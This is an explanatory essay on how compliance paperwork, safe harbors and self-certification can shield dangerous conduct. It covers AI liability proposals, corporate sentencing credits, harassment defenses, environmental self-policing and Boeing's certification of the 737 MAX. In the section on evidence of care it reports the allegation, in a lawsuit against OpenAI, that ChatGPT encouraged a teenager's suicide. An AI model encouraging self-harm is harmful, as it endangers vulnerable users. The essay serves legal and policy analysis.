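# Compliance theater and self-certification: when safety paperwork shields dangerous conduct

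## How paperwork becomes a legal defense

Many laws treat a company more leniently if it can point to a compliance program, a certificate or a published safety plan. Lawmakers have done this in employment, data security, product safety and, in the past few years, artificial intelligence. Often they also let the company write the plan, or decide for itself whether it has followed it. They hope firms will organize for safety before an accident. But a firm can pay for a plan without changing its conduct, and the paperwork might then protect it from the consequences of conduct that is still dangerous.

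### The terms

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a firm from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. The phrase comes from shipping, and Davies (2020), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, dates its legal use to the 1950s. One American example is E-Verify, a federal database in which employers can check whether a new hire may legally work in the country. The law professor Susan Morse explains in *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025) that an employer that ran the check pays no penalty if the worker later turns out to have been ineligible. Employers may still lawfully accept other proof, such as a green card.

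Regulated parties tend to meet the condition that protects them, whether or not it serves its purpose. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that it would not flag them for an audit if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrollment. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. Morse attributes the drop to administrators' wish to avoid an audit.

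In self-certification, a firm formally states that it meets a standard, much as a traveler makes a declaration by walking through the "nothing to declare" lane at an airport. In delegated certification, a regulator has the firm's employees do its checking and approving work. Boeing employees did such work for the US aviation regulator on the 737 MAX airliner.

Cosmetic compliance, popularly called "compliance theater," means compliance structures that reduce a firm's legal exposure without reducing its harmful conduct. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) argued that American law rewards such structures. A restaurant's hourly cleaning log is an example if all the initials are added at closing time. Neither term implies an intent to deceive, because the restaurant's manager may sincerely believe in the log.

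### What the paperwork can buy

Paperwork can help a defendant in at least five ways, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Immunity is the strongest legal defense. A firm with immunity does not have to answer a claim, however strong the evidence of carelessness, unless the statute makes an exception. In 2024 Florida's legislature passed a bill to give local governments and companies immunity from tort claims (lawsuits over civil wrongs) arising from cybersecurity incidents, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

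With an affirmative defense, the lawsuit goes ahead, but the defendant wins if it proves that it met the defense's conditions. Utah created one in 2021 for companies that keep a written cybersecurity program and suffer a data breach anyway (*Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies*, 2021). Ohio's earlier statute requires a company to comply with its program, while Utah's requires it to "reasonably" comply, and the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) pointed out that a company might use that word to excuse departures from its own protocols. A Texas statute in force since January 2026 applies the same kind of defense to AI. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads it, a company can defeat a penalty claim by the state attorney general if it substantially complies with a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, or with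 another recognized framework. DLA Piper calls this a safe harbor, while Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* lists it among affirmative defenses. Both labels fit, because the statute offers protection in exchange for compliance and a company claims that protection in court as an affirmative defense.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the court starts by assuming something, such as that the firm took reasonable care, but contrary evidence can overturn that assumption. A firm can therefore meet every condition for the presumption and still lose. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Ball (2025) proposes a full shield for frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) if they pass private certification. He considers a presumption as a softer version, but thinks some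 companies might then decline to take part. However, a company may benefit more from a presumption it earns by filing a document than from a defense that requires it to prove to a jury that it did what the document describes.

Paperwork can also reduce the penalty a company faces. Connecticut's cybersecurity statute, as Troutman Pepper describes it, protects a company only against punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. Victims can still recover their losses.

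A firm can show a court its safety documents as evidence of care. This is the weakest legal benefit of paperwork, and it requires no special rule. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a current example. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that the model had passed thorough testing and cited its published safety scorecard, which a jury would be free to find unpersuasive.

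### How much fault a shield covers

The value of a legal defense also depends on the degree of fault that defeats it. Negligence is a failure to use reasonable care, which American juries judge by asking what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. As the legal publication Lawfare explains, AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, though the exact wording varies by state. Recklessness is conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk.

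Suppose a company stores solvent in a tank. If it misses an inspection that a careful company would have made, it is negligent. If it never inspects the tank, a court may well find gross negligence. If an inspector reports a crack and the managers keep filling the tank, they are reckless.

A shield that a company loses only for recklessness would therefore protect one that missed a single inspection, and quite possibly one that never inspected anything. It even gives managers some reason not to inspect, because carelessness becomes recklessness once they receive a report of a crack. Ball's shield is narrower because a developer loses it for conduct that would legally qualify as reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He leaves the meaning of those terms to existing law. A developer that was merely negligent would keep its protection.

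Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes even if it can prove it was careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would apply this rule to frontier developers. American policymakers are divided on developer liability. In March 2026, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

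### Why lawmakers offer the bargain

The case for safe harbors starts from the weaknesses of lawsuits. Ball argues that without legislation, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first real safety standards for AI, in whatever order accidents bring cases before them. Awards for similar injuries vary widely. He reports that only about half of the money paid out in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal program that compensates vaccine injuries. He adds that in the 1980s, makers of vaccines and aircraft, among many others, could not afford liability insurance or could not get it at all. Firms that cannot predict their liability may hold back investment that would have done more good than harm.

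Fairness is another argument for the defense. *Providing a Safe Harbor for Those Who Play by the Rules* (Ausness, 2008) describes a fire at a facility owned by a company called NHC. The rules did not require sprinklers in that type of building, and state inspectors had found the facility in full compliance with the fire code only months earlier. Victims sued anyway, and NHC settled. One might say that if the public wanted sprinklers, it should have required them in the code.

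The strongest argument for such a defense is that liability can discourage companies from testing their own products. Developers know far more about their systems than regulators, courts or outside academics do, so everyone else depends on their testing. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a company that investigates its product's dangers also creates a record for people who may sue it. That record may help prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which makes punitive damages possible.

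A safe harbor can reverse that incentive if it requires testing and disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on regimes in which a firm can receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. These regimes have exclusions for serious or bad-faith cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further, using evidence from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that comprehensive documentation both improves safety and lowers the liability of responsible developers.

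These are good reasons to reward testing, disclosure and adherence to a clear rule, but not to reward a document that nobody compares with the firm's conduct. Legislatures could also encourage testing without offering a shield. Ramakrishnan suggests they consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harms or to employ independent evaluators, though he doubts that any change to liability can replace regulation in advance. The certainty that a shield provides may not last. Davies traces a 1959 exemption for garment-industry unions that courts at first enforced almost absolutely, then weighed case by case, and finally subjected to a duty of good faith.

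### Four questions

Whether an arrangement reduces danger depends largely on who writes the standard, who judges whether the firm met it, what evidence that judge sees, and what the firm gains.

A firm that writes its own standard can write an easy one. Having outsiders write the standard helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the European Union, an AI system is presumed to conform to the AI Act if the company follows officially recognized technical standards. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that companies assessing themselves may look for the minimum that satisfies the metric. The firm, an auditor it pays, a regulator or a court may judge whether the standard was met, and each has different reasons to look closely.

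Evidence is the easiest of the four to overlook. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that process documentation "makes no falsifiable claim about system behaviour". A file can show that a risk committee met every month without showing how often the system fails. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) similarly states that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organization's management and does not establish that any particular system complies with the AI Act.

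Under Ball's proposal, private bodies licensed by a government commission would both write the standards and judge compliance through yearly audits. The evidence of compliance would therefore be limited to what those audits cover. The developer would gain protection from all tort claims over customers' misuse of its models.

### A worked example

Suppose that real precautions cost a firm 10, in any unit, and that documents describing precautions cost 1. The firm's expected liability (the chance of an accident multiplied by what it would owe) is 15 without precautions and 3 with them, since some accidents happen anyway. The table gives the firm's total expected cost under three legal rules. In the last column, a check finds the precautions missing with probability q, and the firm then loses its protection.

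| Firm's choice | No safe harbor | Documents alone earn full protection | Protection lost if a check finds precautions missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Precautions only | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Documents only | 16 | 1 | 1 + 15q |
| Both | 14 | 11 | 11 |

Without a safe harbor, the firm takes precautions and skips the documents, at a cost of 13. If documents alone protect it from liability, it buys only the documents, at a cost of 1. The firm saves 12, and the people it endangers now bear an expected loss of 15 without compensation.

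With a check, precautions become the cheaper choice when

1 + 15q > 11, so q > 10/15, or two-thirds.

The cost of the documents doesn't affect the threshold, because the firm pays it either way. The threshold is the cost of precautions divided by the liability the firm would face without them.

A rate of two-thirds is hard to reach. If a regulator inspects one firm in ten, q cannot exceed 0.1, and a firm that has only documents expects to pay at most 2.5. An added fine can make up for rare checks, but at q = 0.1 it must exceed 85, since 0.1 × (15 + 85) = 10. Immunity can also lower q, because it can end the case before anyone examines what the firm did, whereas an affirmative defense still leaves a court to examine it.

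The arithmetic rests on three assumptions: the firm minimizes expected cost, the check never faults a firm that took precautions, and the firm can pay what it owes. The last assumption fails for catastrophes. If the firm's limited assets cap its expected liability at 9, skipping precautions that cost 10 is cheaper under all three rules, whatever the value of q. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about AI accidents large enough to bankrupt a developer.

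The example also assumes that writing the documents does not improve safety. Suppose instead that the documents alone cut expected harm from 15 to some lower figure, and that liability equals harm. Without a safe harbor, the firm bears the whole cost of its choice, so it will write the documents if they bring expected harm below 12 and take precautions if they do not. A safe harbor for documents alone cannot improve on that outcome. It could help if liability is less than the harm, for instance because many victims never sue, and the firm would otherwise do nothing. Whether compliance programs reduce harm at all is an empirical question.

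## Lighter penalties for firms with compliance programs

Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, a company in the United States is generally guilty of federal crimes its employees commit on its behalf, even if its directors knew nothing about them. If a sales manager fixes prices, the company is guilty too, even if it had banned price-fixing and trained the manager to avoid it. An internal compliance program (the rules, training, monitoring and reporting channels a company uses to keep its staff within the law) is no defense to such a charge. But it can lower the fine, and prosecutors may decide not to bring the charge because of it. In harassment cases, it can help the company defeat the claim.

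### The sentencing discount

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, wrote the guidelines that federal judges use to sentence organizations. They took effect in November 1991. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), the Commission's thirty-year review, recounts their history. A Senate report had criticized fines so small that companies could write them off as a cost of doing business. The Commission first considered basing fines either on the offender's culpability or on the harm done and the odds of detection. Witnesses at public hearings later raised the idea of rewarding compliance programs. A working group of private defense attorneys proposed factors that should reduce a fine, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and company lawyers testified about what a good program contains.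 Firms that would have to meet the standard thus helped write it, although federal agencies and academics also testified.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a program must be "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct". The company needs written standards, a board that understands and oversees the program, and a senior person responsible for it. The staff who run it day to day need adequate resources and direct access to the board. The company must also train its people, audit for crime, let employees report suspicions without fear of retaliation, discipline offenders, and reassess its risks periodically. Failure to prevent the offense in question does not necessarily disqualify the program. This clause is all but necessary because every company at sentencing has failed to prevent a crime, but it also weakens the most obvious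 evidence that a program did not work.

The judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offense levels, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5. The score rises if managers took part in the offense or tolerated it, or if the company has a record of similar misconduct, violated a court order or obstructed justice. An effective compliance program lowers the score by 3 points. The score determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine.

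For a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments:

Score 5: 1.00 × $10 million to 2.00 × $10 million = $10 million to $20 million

Score 5 − 3 = 2: 0.40 × $10 million to 0.80 × $10 million = $4 million to $8 million

The program cuts both ends of the range by 60%. Its value changes once other adjustments enter the calculation.

| Company's situation | Score | Fine range on a $10 million base |
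|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Effective program | 2 | $4–8 million |
| Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 3 | $6–12 million |
| Effective program, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | $0.5–2 million |
| Prompt self-report, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, no program | 0 | $0.5–2 million |
| Senior executive involved, at least 5,000 employees, no credits | 10 | $20–40 million |

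A company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates and accepts responsibility gets the lowest fine range even without a compliance program. Credit for a program would lower its score to −3, but the multipliers stop falling at zero, so the credit could at most lower the fine within the same range. The credit helps a company most if it did not report itself. These reductions do not affect restitution to victims, and the judge adds to the fine any gain from the crime that the company has not otherwise paid back.

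The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) revises the dollar amounts in the offense table for inflation, and the Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) gives November 1, 2026 as the effective date. The multipliers are ratios, so the adjustment does not affect the calculation above.

A company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offense it knows about. It usually also loses the credit if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. For companies with fewer than 200 employees, that involvement creates only a rebuttable presumption that the program was ineffective. Since 2010, a company of any size can also keep the credit after an executive's crime if it meets demanding conditions, which cover what its program did as well as how it was set up. Its compliance staff must report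 directly to the board and have had no part in the offense. The program must have caught the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly.

### Eleven companies in thirty years

Courts have almost never given the credit. Grilli and colleagues found that eleven of the 4,946 organizations sentenced in federal court from fiscal year 1992 through 2021 received it. The full total somewhat exaggerates the rarity, because the fine guidelines do not cover environmental crimes and several other common offenses, and judges skip them for companies that cannot pay. But even among the 2,421 organizations to which judges applied the guidelines, only about 0.5% received the credit.

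About 90% of sentenced organizations had no compliance program, and 398 had one of some kind. Even if all eleven programs that earned the credit were among those 398, fewer than 3% earned it. Some of the 398, though, were sentenced for offenses to which the credit doesn't apply.

Six of the eleven firms had fewer than 50 employees, and none had reported its offense to the authorities. In seven cases the court also added points because people with authority in the company had joined in the crime or tolerated it. The Commission cannot say what the firms' programs did well, because the reports that probation officers prepare for judges do not fully describe the programs. Thirty years of sentencing have therefore produced very little public evidence of what a court considers an effective program.

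The Commission suggests that lacking a program may contribute to prosecution, but the figures fit other explanations equally well. About 70% of sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and firms of that size seldom employ compliance staff. Companies with good programs may commit fewer crimes, or commit as many but settle before sentencing. By fiscal year 2021, when courts sentenced only 90 organizations, 58% of them reported having a program, so a program alone does not keep a company out of court.

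### The decision not to charge

Compliance programs bring a larger benefit before sentencing, when prosecutors decide whether to charge a company. In 1999 Eric Holder, then Deputy Attorney General, told federal prosecutors to weigh the company's program in that decision. A prosecutor who is satisfied with the program may drop the case or agree to defer prosecution while the company reforms. Neither outcome leads to a sentence, so neither appears in the Commission's count. Either outcome can also be worth far more than 60% off a fine, since a conviction may drive away customers and threaten the company's survival.

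Large companies gain the most from this leniency. Laufer observed in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) that prosecutors usually spared large public corporations a conviction and used civil and administrative proceedings instead. Small private businesses made up more than 95% of corporate convictions in an average year. The companies best able to afford an elaborate compliance program were therefore the least likely to need the sentencing discount.

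A judge gives the credit only for a program that existed when the crime occurred. Prosecutors consider the program both at that time and when they decide on charges, so a company that had a poor program can improve its position by building a better one during the investigation. This gives the company a good reason to reform, but it also lets the company put off the expense until someone catches it.

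Prosecutors in the Justice Department's Criminal Division use a guidance document called *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), which the department first published in 2017. *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) reports that the department updated it in September 2024. The guidance has three basic questions, which are whether the program is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. The department describes the many questions beneath these as "neither a checklist nor a formula".

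To judge whether a compliance program works in practice, prosecutors look at how the misconduct came to light, how the company investigated it, whether the company found the root cause, and what it then changed. They also consider whether the company tests and revises its controls. When they assess the program's design, they may also ask practical questions, such as whether training affected employees' behavior, whether anyone has used the reporting hotline, and whether the company has ever followed a report from start to finish to see what happens to it. The Justice Department said that TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 over its money-laundering controls, had a program that appeared adequate on paper.

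These are much better questions than whether a code of conduct exists. But the company has most of the information needed to answer them, and its lawyers usually present it. The prosecutor reviews the program after a known failure, during a negotiation that both sides may want to finish.

In March 2026 the department changed the terms of that negotiation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, prosecutors will now decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. Only antitrust cases fall outside the policy. The company also pays no penalties and need not accept an outside monitor (Davis Polk, 2026). Disclosure earns this reward, and it is hard to fake because the company must hand prosecutors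 a violation. A compliance program still helps, since a company cannot report a crime it has not found. But a company that thinks nobody else will find the crime may prefer to keep quiet. Over the thirty years the Commission reviewed, only 1.5% of organizations sentenced under the fine guidelines earned the five-point reduction for reporting themselves.

### Harassment policies as a defense

Employment law gives internal procedures a more direct role. In June 1998 the Supreme Court decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both about supervisors who had sexually harassed women who worked under them. The Court held employers vicariously liable for such harassment, but allowed an employer to avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint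 procedure or otherwise avoid harm. An employer can't use this defense if the supervisor fired, demoted or took another tangible employment action against the employee.

The two cases show that the defense can depend on whether employees knew about the harassment policy and whether they complained. Beth Ann Faragher was a lifeguard whose employer, the city, had a policy but had never distributed it to the beach staff. The Court held that the city could not use the defense. Kimberly Ellerth, a salesperson, knew her company had a policy but did not complain to anyone in authority about her supervisor. The Court gave the company a chance to prove the defense.

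In practice, an employer can prove the first element largely with the policy, a signed acknowledgment, and a training record, although the Court did not say that a written policy is enough. The employee then has to explain why she did not complain. She may have had good reason to expect retaliation, but that is harder to document. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Court added that an employer's good-faith efforts to comply with discrimination law can protect it from punitive damages for its managers' decisions.

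### How cosmetic programs could earn real credit

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in 2003 that giving lighter penalties to firms with compliance programs rests on the unproven assumption that compliance structures reduce misconduct.

Krawiec's argument begins with the incompleteness of law. A legislature cannot foresee every situation, so it uses words such as "reasonable" and "effective" and leaves others to decide what they mean. She takes the idea from the economics of contracts, in which parties leave gaps and negotiate over them later. The sentencing guidelines support her point. They require a company to take "reasonable steps" and "appropriate" disciplinary measures, but nobody could work out from those words how many auditors a bank needs.

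Next, the people with the most at stake fill the gaps: companies and their advisers, including lawyers, ethics consultants and human resources staff. Compliance consulting was already a multibillion-dollar industry when she wrote, and those who sell compliance programs have little reason to conclude that they don't work.

Third, courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether a program is effective, especially after the event, and a company can easily copy the outward signs of a good one. If 4,000 employees completed an online course, the records look much the same whether they learned something or just clicked through it.

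Courts therefore reward visible compliance structures, so a company that profits from illegal conduct can buy them, reduce its liability and carry on. According to Krawiec, a company might do this because low penalties or rare detection make the violation profitable, or because managers collect the profits while shareholders bear the losses. Honest companies also suffer, since they must buy the same structures to avoid harsh treatment when an employee eventually breaks the law.

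She does not claim that most managers are cynical, and she accepts that cooperative regulation may succeed elsewhere. I think the first two steps are hard to dispute.

The third matters most, and how far it holds depends on the setting. The fourth does not follow automatically either, because a court that cannot tell good programs from bad ones might refuse credit to nearly all of them. Judges at criminal sentencings have come close to doing that. Krawiec's argument fits prosecutors' negotiations and employment cases better than it fits the sentencing discount.

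Laufer's "paradox of compliance" is another reason why even a sincere program may decay. He compares compliance to insurance, which creates moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A company may likewise buy just enough compliance to move liability off itself, and then have less reason to be careful. The loss falls on individual employees. Because a company's culpability depends so much on whether top managers were involved, it does best if the crime appears to be the work of a "wayward" subordinate, and Laufer describes company lawyers helping prosecutors build cases against such employees. The guidelines deny credit if an executive was willfully ignorant of the crime, but this has to be proved, and a manager who sets an impossible sales target and never asks how the staff met it may leave no evidence of involvement.

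### What judges did with the policies

The best test of Krawiec's fourth step comes from employment law. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It recorded whether judges merely mentioned structures such as grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, treated them as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, or deferred to them. Judges deferred when they accepted a structure's presence as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it was adequate.

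Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on attributes of the organization. Employers devise procedures in response to a vague law, the procedures become normal, and judges come to treat them as what the law requires. Edelman and her co-authors call this process legal endogeneity. Nearly all of the opinions predate *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, so the trend did not begin with those rulings.

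The study is limited because most disputes end without a judicial opinion, and because a judge who defers to a procedure may happen to be right about it. We can't tell whether deference is a mistake without evidence about what the procedures do.

In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) followed 805 companies over 32 years. Because harassment is hard to measure directly, they tracked the number of women in management, reasoning that women often leave jobs where they are harassed. The share of women managers tended to fall after companies introduced formal grievance procedures. It also fell after harassment training for ordinary employees, but rose after training that taught managers to notice trouble and intervene. The measure is indirect, and companies did not adopt the programs at random. Still, the results raise doubts about a defense that employers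 commonly support with a grievance procedure and a training record. They are also evidence against dismissing compliance programs altogether, since manager training, a common component, appeared to help.

### Self-policing under inspection

Environmental regulation offers the strongest evidence that self-policing can work. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy of waiving or reducing the punitive part of the penalty for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They asked when facilities that had publicly committed to police themselves under this policy followed through with better compliance.

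Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment to self-regulate when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can usefully supplement conventional enforcement but cannot replace it.

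This qualifies Krawiec's third step. An inspector can visit a plant and check its emissions controls, so a regulator doesn't have to rely on the company's account of its own program. In the earlier worked example, frequent inspection would raise the chance of finding that the precautions are missing. Who does the checking also matters. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. The finding about poor compliers is less comforting, because regulators most want to change how those facilities behave.

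A companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement effort away from them. Toffel and Short considered this lighter enforcement deserved. But if close inspection is part of what makes firms keep their promises, a regulator that rewards a promise with fewer inspections risks making the firm less likely to keep it. Neither study settles how much inspection a regulator can safely withdraw.

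More recent work has examined internal hotlines, which nearly every large company now has. For *Paper versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) contacted the hotlines of roughly 250 firms to see whether they worked, and found that about a fifth had some impediment to reporting. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used records from a large hotline provider and found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This is a correlation, and companies whose employees report more may simply be better run. Still, it suggests that prosecutors should be more worried when a hotline receives few or no reports than when it receives many.

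Together these two studies weaken the claim that outsiders cannot tell a working program from a cosmetic one. Soltes found broken hotlines without a subpoena. A prosecutor or regulator could run the same test before any crime came to light, when the company would have no investigation to prepare for.

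## Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

Delegated certification goes further than a compliance program, because company employees do part of the government's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and Boeing employees did much of that work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

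### What the FAA delegates

An airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished plane matches the approved design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). Boeing employees can act for the FAA on all three.

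Federal agencies relied on private individuals to help inspect and test aircraft as early as the 1920s, and the FAA has used manufacturers' employees since its creation in 1958. After seeking the industry's views, an FAA advisory committee recommended in 1998 letting companies take on a broad range of certification tasks. The FAA set up the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program for this in 2005, and Boeing joined it in 2009.

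In rough outline, Boeing starts by proposing certification plans for a new model, each of which sets out how the company will show that part of the aircraft meets federal rules. FAA staff decide which plans to review themselves and which to delegate to Boeing's ODA unit. On a delegated plan, Boeing's design engineers prepare the tests and analyses, and another Boeing employee, called an authorized representative, decides on the FAA's behalf whether they show compliance. The FAA issues the type certificate at the end.

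The FAA at first kept 58 of the MAX's 93 certification plans and delegated the other 35 to Boeing, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process was a panel of aviation experts that the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes. The FAA delegated more of the plans over the five-year project as it grew more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work.

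By law, an authorized representative acts for the FAA and independently of their employer, Boeing, but Boeing still pays their salary. During the MAX program, the lead administrator of the ODA unit was also a Boeing vice president, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that report after an 18-month investigation.

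The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and can overturn a representative's decision. To use either power, it has to learn that something is wrong.

The FAA argues that delegation lets its limited staff focus on safety-critical and novel features while company employees handle routine tasks. Its staff is indeed limited. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 employees and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers.

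### An amendment to a 1967 design

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX under an amendment to the type certificate it had held for the 737 since 1967. For an amendment, the FAA examines only the changes and whatever they affect, much as American regulators clear many medical devices because they resemble an earlier product. This is a sensible way to save work when most of a plane has flown safely for decades.

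Boeing also avoided having to install a modern warning system on the MAX, one that displays faults to the pilots and helps them decide which to deal with first. Airliners with new type certificates have commonly had such a system since 1982. Boeing argued that installing it on the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without the system. The House committee thought it might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

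Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the MAX close to its predecessor. The program's managers wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have led to a simulator training requirement.

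The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a completely new type certificate would have produced a safer plane. The experts consistently said no, because the extra work would have gone into parts that had not changed. That reasoning is persuasive for new features such as the flight-control software, which the FAA had to consider either way, but less so for the warning system, because Boeing obtained its exception under rules for changed products. The committee also wanted closer study of how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft and how changes add up over the years.

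### How MCAS got through

The MAX's engines were larger than those of the older 737 and sat farther forward, which made the nose tend to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the nose seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

MCAS estimated the nose's position from the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The plane had two sensors for this, a small vane on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with a switch, but MCAS would reset after five seconds and push again, for as long as the false reading lasted.

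Whether one sensor was acceptable depended on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Aircraft engineers grade each possible failure by its worst likely effect, and FAA rules do not allow a single failure to have a "catastrophic" effect. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major," two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and respond quickly.

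Under federal guidance, pilots were expected to respond within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing recognized in its own hazard assessments that a reaction this slow could be catastrophic. If reviewers had planned for such slow reactions, they would have had to raise the hazard grade, and a design that relied on one sensor would have failed the review.

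Four authorized representatives knew about the simulator result. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. It also acknowledged that Boeing had no legal duty to share the result with the agency.

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system on the 737. According to the minutes of their meeting, if they emphasized it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." An authorized representative, whose job was to review the design on the FAA's behalf, concurred. The committee found no evidence that the FAA learned of the plan.

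In 2015 a representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The design stayed as it was.

The MAX first flew in January 2016. Two months later, to meet certification requirements for the plane's handling near a stall, Boeing engineers extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Two senior managers approved the change, and within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Committee staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

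Most MAX pilots therefore did not know that MCAS existed, although Boeing's hazard assessment counted on them to correct its mistakes.

In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, a combination that closely resembled what happened in both accidents. Those concerns did not reach the FAA. In September, six months after the redesign, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer to Boeing, including the MCAS logic. The FAA justifies delegation as a way to free its staff to study what is novel and safety-critical. MCAS was both, but neither Boeing nor the FAA had classified it as safety-critical.

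The FAA certified the MAX on March 8, 2017. That August, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. The Congressional Research Service, summarizing a government audit, reports that Boeing never formally notified its customers or the FAA, but did mention the problem in revised certification documents that October. The FAA therefore had the information, but nobody had pointed it out to the agency. Boeing kept delivering planes with the defect.

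### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power. The next day the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a new crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane hit the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people aboard.

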